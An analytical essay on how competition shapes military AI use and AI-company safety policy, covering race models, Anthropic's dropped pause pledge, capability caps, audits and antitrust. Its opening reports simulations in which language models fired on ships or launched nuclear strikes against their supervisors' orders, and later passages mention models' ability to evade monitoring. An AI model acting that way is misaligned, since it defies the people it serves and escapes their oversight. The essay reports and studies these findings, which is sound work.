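Commanders want weapons that obey them. An AI system that attacked without permission could wreck a plan, kill its own side's soldiers or drag a government into a war, so an army would have strong reasons to get rid of it. Some models would not be obedient enough. When Lamparth and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the president wanted to protect American troops and ships and avoid escalating the crisis, the model became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which newer models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

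Armed forces that want control over their AI weed out disobedience more reliably than aggression. A system can carry out every order and still keep giving its commander targets, alarming estimates of the enemy's plans and reasons to act today. Elbaum and Panter's instruction would make such a system calmer, but only if somebody wanted that and gave the instruction.

Armies also drop weapons that do not work. The United States cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1985, after spending more than a billion dollars on it, because it had performed badly in tests. Many of today's models would also look unreliable, given how often they change their answers. Rejecting erratic systems could favour restraint by accident. The two models in the benchmark that chose nuclear options most often, GLM and DeepSeek, were also the least consistent in the escalation scenarios. But the link is weak,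 since Gemini was the most consistent model in those scenarios and recommended the use of nuclear weapons more often than any other.

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such a promise can hold even if a rival automates more, because a state whose missiles can survive a first strike does not have to fire first, so it gives up little by keeping a person in charge.

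These promises cover the final decision but leave out much of what leads to it. The American plan that Fujimoto and Benz describe would also link nuclear command and communications to the wider network in which AI sorts information. The promises don't cover border clashes, naval encounters or cyberattacks, any of which could start a nuclear crisis. A president who alone can order a launch may still rely on software to estimate what the enemy will do next and how much time is left. If the software wrongly reports that time is running out, the president could face the same kind of deadline that preceded GPT-5.2's nuclear strikes in Payne's games.

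## Are AI companies under this pressure, and can agreements relieve it?

Most of the AI that ministries and armies use comes from a few companies, which compete for customers, staff and investment. If competition makes these companies less careful, the effects reach every institution that buys from them. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development, and Google's AI leaders agreed. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, because none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage.

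### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cites a collective action problem as the reason. If one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

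In an accompanying post, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Capability levels were much harder to measure than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards planned for later models, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

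Critics thought competition explained most of Anthropic's decision to ease its safety restrictions. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

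The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on Anthropic's rivals. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every frontier competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Both conditions are hard to meet, and neither covers a close race in which one rival is careless.

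OpenAI's policy allows adjustment in the other direction. In April 2025 the company said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the rival. A company with this clause does not have to lower its standards first, but it could lower them after a single careless competitor does.

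### Selection, incentives or a change of mind?

Anthropic changed its policy as a knowing response to incentives. It predicted that a company that paused would lose influence, and acted on that prediction. Selection cannot explain the decision directly, because the same company changed its own policy and published its reasons. No company that paused had gone bankrupt, and Anthropic did not copy a more successful competitor.

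A change of mind may also explain part of Anthropic's decision, since even without rivals it would have learned that its tests were ambiguous. But if it had only lost faith in its tests, it would have had no reason to make its remaining promises depend on competitors, so the rivals probably mattered a good deal. OpenAI's clause is easier to classify because it refers only to what another developer does.

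Safety practices have spread between companies too. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first safety policy. This looks like imitation, but the British government was also asking AI companies for such policies before its safety summit in November 2023. Some companies may have been responding to that same request.

How the market treats a cautious company is harder to tell. Anthropic kept its pledge for almost two and a half years, and by September 2026 Martin was calling it the world's most valuable AI startup. The pledge did not ruin the company, but it never forced a pause either, and Anthropic says the safeguards it did introduce came at a reasonable cost. No leading company has yet stopped for six months, so we don't know how customers and investors would respond. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026)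 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars, which they can justify only by continuing to improve their models. Martin notes that AI shares fell after the calls for a slowdown, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety concerns would delay his company's sale.

Selection may already be changing who works at AI companies. Mills mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 because of his concerns about safety. Suppose 30% of a company's employees are seriously worried, and a fifth of them leave each year, compared with a twentieth of the others. After three years, only about 20% of those who remain are worried, even if nobody has changed their mind. The company would become bolder without anyone deciding that it should. New recruits could offset this, and those who leave may start a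 more cautious company, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic set out to do.

### A model of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe.

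A simpler example than theirs shows the incentives. All companies have equal resources. Each company's chance of winning is its share of the companies' total spending on speed. The chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe is the fraction of the winner's resources spent on speed. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every company loses 100 if there is one.

Suppose three companies each put 25% into speed. Each has a one in three chance of winning and a 75% chance of being safe if it does, so it gains 25 on average. The 25% risk of catastrophe costs it 25, which leaves nothing. If all three cut speed to 12.5%, each would average about 17. But a company that went back to 25% while the other two held still would win half the time and average almost 19, so the restraint would not last. With *n* companies, nobody can gain by changing course alone once each of them puts

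*x* = (*n* − 1)/(3*n* − 1)

of its resources into speed.

| Companies | Resources spent on speed | Chance of catastrophe | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −14 |
| 10 | 31% | 31% | −24 |

With five companies, all of them would be better off if AGI never arrived. Yet a company that quit would still suffer from a catastrophe that one of the others caused, and its average payoff would be −29 instead of −14. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, AGI also has a positive expected value for each company only below a critical number of companies. Above that number, they race even though the expected value is negative. This could explain why executives who warn about AI also spend billions on it.

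More resources per company always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses when the number of companies passes the critical number. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that when there are few companies, extra resources may make them safer, so restricting computing power could increase risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize, underestimate the dangers, and overlook that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the example, if each company lost 1,000 instead of 100 in a catastrophe, three companies would put only about 6% of their resources into speed. The pressure to race therefore depends partly on what executives believe, and evidence about the dangers could reduce it without any agreement.

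### Can one company slow the others down?

The Chicago researchers find that one company's credible promise to be cautious can lead its competitors to slow down too. In their two-company example, if one company commits to spending only 10% on speed, its rival does best to cut its own share from 20% to about 15%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 20% to 13%, and the cautious company's average payoff rises from 20 to 22.

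This counts against Anthropic's reasoning, since here a unilateral commitment makes everyone safer and leaves the company that makes it better off. However, the rival's payoff also rises, from 20 to 38. If companies with higher payoffs grow faster or attract more imitators, the cautious company will lose ground, and restraint can become less common even though it benefits the company that practices it.

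Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about one company acting alone. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing power they all put into research, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%. If only one company follows the rule, the others slow down, but less than they would if all were bound by it.

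Racing companies go too fast in this model because each counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and because each wants to beat the others to the prize. Gan finds that removing the contest for the prize first, before the other cause, would close more than 90% of the gap in risk. But the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that companies would choose to race at that speed. His results depend on both assumptions.

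In Gan's model, companies choose one research share and keep it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two companies watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of it. If the danger is then constant, both companies do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever when the yearly hazard exceeds

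(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

where *α* is the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own progress and *β* the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Suppose a year of full-speed progress by both raises profits by about 10%, and safety advances at 60% of top speed. The threshold is then 4% a year.

Companies may race even when they would all benefit from restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when risk is low and hold back without any regulator when it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do. A company that holds back does so partly because its rival would respond to a sprint, as the retaliators do in the hawk-dove game. Secrecy weakens this deterrent, because a company that can hide a new model for months before releasing it can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

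### When careful companies spread without rules

The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues treated the race as an evolutionary process in *To Regulate or Not* (2020). Companies imitate whichever practices earn the most. A company that skips precautions moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything. Suppose the prize is so large that other gains and costs hardly matter, and that *s* is 1.5. If a safe company that won alone would earn 100 per round, the average payoffs are:

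| | Against a safe company | Against an unsafe company |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a safe company | 50 | 0 |
| Payoff to an unsafe company | 150 × (1 − *p*) | 75 × (1 − *p*) |

If *p* is 50%, companies earn 50 each when all are safe and 37.5 when none are. But a single unsafe company among safe ones earns 75, so others copy it. Companies earn more when all are safe than when none are if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, or 33%. But if safe and unsafe companies start in equal numbers, safe conduct spreads only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, companies would therefore gain from a rule requiring safety, because imitation alone would not make them safe. Above 78%, they need no rule. Below 33%, a rule would reduce their earnings, though the calculation leaves out harm to everyone else.

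Safe conduct can win in this model because the setback hits only the company that took the risk. In the Chicago model, the catastrophe hits everybody. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that a shared loss may do little to deter a company from going first, because if it would suffer the same damage whether it or a rival did so, the damage cancels out when it compares its options.

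People in experiments behave somewhat as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. An evolutionary model with a few simple conditional strategies reproduced the pattern. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models adopt more extreme policies than people in a similar race, where the unsafe move is also 1.5 times as fast as the safe one. Companies that let AI plan their strategy could therefore respond to falling behind differently than experiments with people suggest. Neither experiment involved real companies, which also have reputations, regulators and employees to consider.

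### Limits on how capable AI becomes

A shared limit would remove the reward for speed beyond a certain point. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

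Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures and acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in reply (Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). By Fudenberg and Koh's argument, this exchange could make restraint easier, because each company can better see whether the other is pulling ahead.

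Kaplan welcomed the idea but doubted that loss was the right measure. Loss does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also make their loss look worse without making the model less capable.

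His last objection is that a cap on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. The cap would then act like the charge for output in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, which put pressure on one trait and also changed another that carried no charge. Kaplan suggests also tracking a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

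In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue despite a cap. Downloadable models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which he considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect, but companies under a cap would have more reason than the developers in his data to look for ways around it.

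### Audits without a speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Its signatories are the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards.

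Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model it does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. Audits can reduce risk by making companies work harder on safety. But even if every company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

Auditors could do more if they reported how capable each company's unreleased models were, because hidden progress makes restraint hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Checking only whether a company had a safety team would not reveal that progress.

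Auditors face selection pressure too. If each AI company hired the auditor it expected to be easiest, strict auditors would lose business to lenient ones, even if no auditor lowered its standards. Mills reports that people already distrust some evaluators because of their close ties to the industry, and that thousands of partly independent agents will be very hard to review in real time. A government could reduce auditors' dependence on the companies by assigning the auditors or paying them itself.

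### Liability and purchasing

Liability makes the company that causes a disaster bear a loss that its rivals do not share. The Chicago model and Han's differ in whether there is such a loss. If the company responsible for the catastrophe in the earlier example lost a further 100, three companies would cut the share they spend on speed from 25% to about 15%. But courts cannot collect from a bankrupt company, and they might no longer exist after the worst catastrophes.

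Compulsory insurance could help by making companies pay for their risks in advance, provided that insurers could tell careful companies from careless ones. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that fierce competition should already lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, since customers pay partly for reliability. But it argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports that they have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities. Insurers also have the least data on these catastrophic risks.

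Large customers can change the criteria more directly. Suppose strict safety testing costs an AI company 2% of its revenue, and the government accounts for a tenth of its sales but buys only from companies that do the testing. If the company makes a 30% profit on those sales, they bring in 3% of its revenue, so testing pays even if no other customer cares. At a 15% profit, they would bring in only 1.5%, which is less than the testing costs, and companies that skipped it would outgrow the others in the rest of the market. The government's rule needs no agreement among rivals. It can also cover armed forces, which liability hardly does, although a defence ministry would have to ask for tests of how a model behaves in a crisis as well as how quickly it finds targets.

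### When is a slowdown a cartel?

On 18 September 2026, within a week of the executives' calls for restraint, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI). According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the public statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but a company may decide on its own to produce less or work more slowly.

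Antitrust law exists because companies often gain by competing less, at their customers' expense. The AI sellers in Tian's simulation learned to avoid undercutting each other, and companies that agreed to release better models less often might likewise save money while customers waited. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the leading companies. A real safety agreement and a cartel could look much the same from outside, since both would leave customers with fewer new models.

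Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Pachocki's limits may be easier to defend than a joint promise because, as Kaplan describes them, each company could adopt them individually. But a company could also abandon such a limit on its own, as Anthropic did with its pledge. A law that bound every company would avoid both the antitrust problem and the risk that one company drops its limits, at least within one country.

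### What could stop competition from deciding?

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, asks the same question about the whole world. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers had poorer nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

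Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want. States or other powerful groups could agree to do the same if they could coordinate well enough. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each society could ignore what its rivals did. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least the probability that all three are absent. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance of no world government, a 70% chance of no strong coordination without one, and a 60% chance of no strong defence if both are absent should put the probability of an evolutionary future at at least about 34%.

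Much of that argument depends on the word "inevitable." Few states have died since 1945, and many keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, such as tight restrictions on nuclear power. Assadi accepts this but thinks it may be temporary. Today's societies are far richer than they need to be to survive, and technology changes so quickly that no set of institutions has time to displace the others before conditions change again. If growth and invention slowed, selection could have time to remove disadvantageous practices. The same may be true of AI companies, whose methods change every few months. If an agreement to slow down made their products more alike, they could end up competing longer on costs, including the cost of safety, unless the agreement also covered safety.

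Strong defence would protect states from competitive pressure better than it would protect companies. A country with a secure nuclear deterrent can refuse to automate its army and still survive, but a company has no similar way to stop its customers from moving to a cheaper rival. To relieve the pressure, companies would need to coordinate or come under a government with authority over all of them. For companies in different countries, that means a treaty or something close to a world government.

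These remedies concentrate power. In the Chicago model, having fewer companies lowers the risk. Going from five companies to two in the example above cuts it from 29% to 20%. But two companies that supplied every government with AI would be very hard to regulate, and a mistake in either one's model would reach half the world. According to OpenAI's statement, competition helps prevent such concentration. Two of the alternatives would not reduce the number of companies. The Chicago researchers find that a cautious public project could induce private companies to slow down, and in Gan's model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their findings at once, because none can then get ahead. Gan notes that publication would also help foreign rivals, and criminals could use the findings too.

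A world government would carry the greatest risk. People could not move to a better-run country, and no rival would expose its failures. AI could also make it permanent. Assadi suggests that AI systems might preserve a set of values indefinitely, enforce laws based on them, and return to an earlier version of themselves if their goals began to drift. He warns that efforts to stop competition from eroding human values could increase other risks. Under his definition, humanity has chosen its future if some group of people once decided what goals to give the AI, so even a small group of rulers who made their own preferences permanent would meet it.
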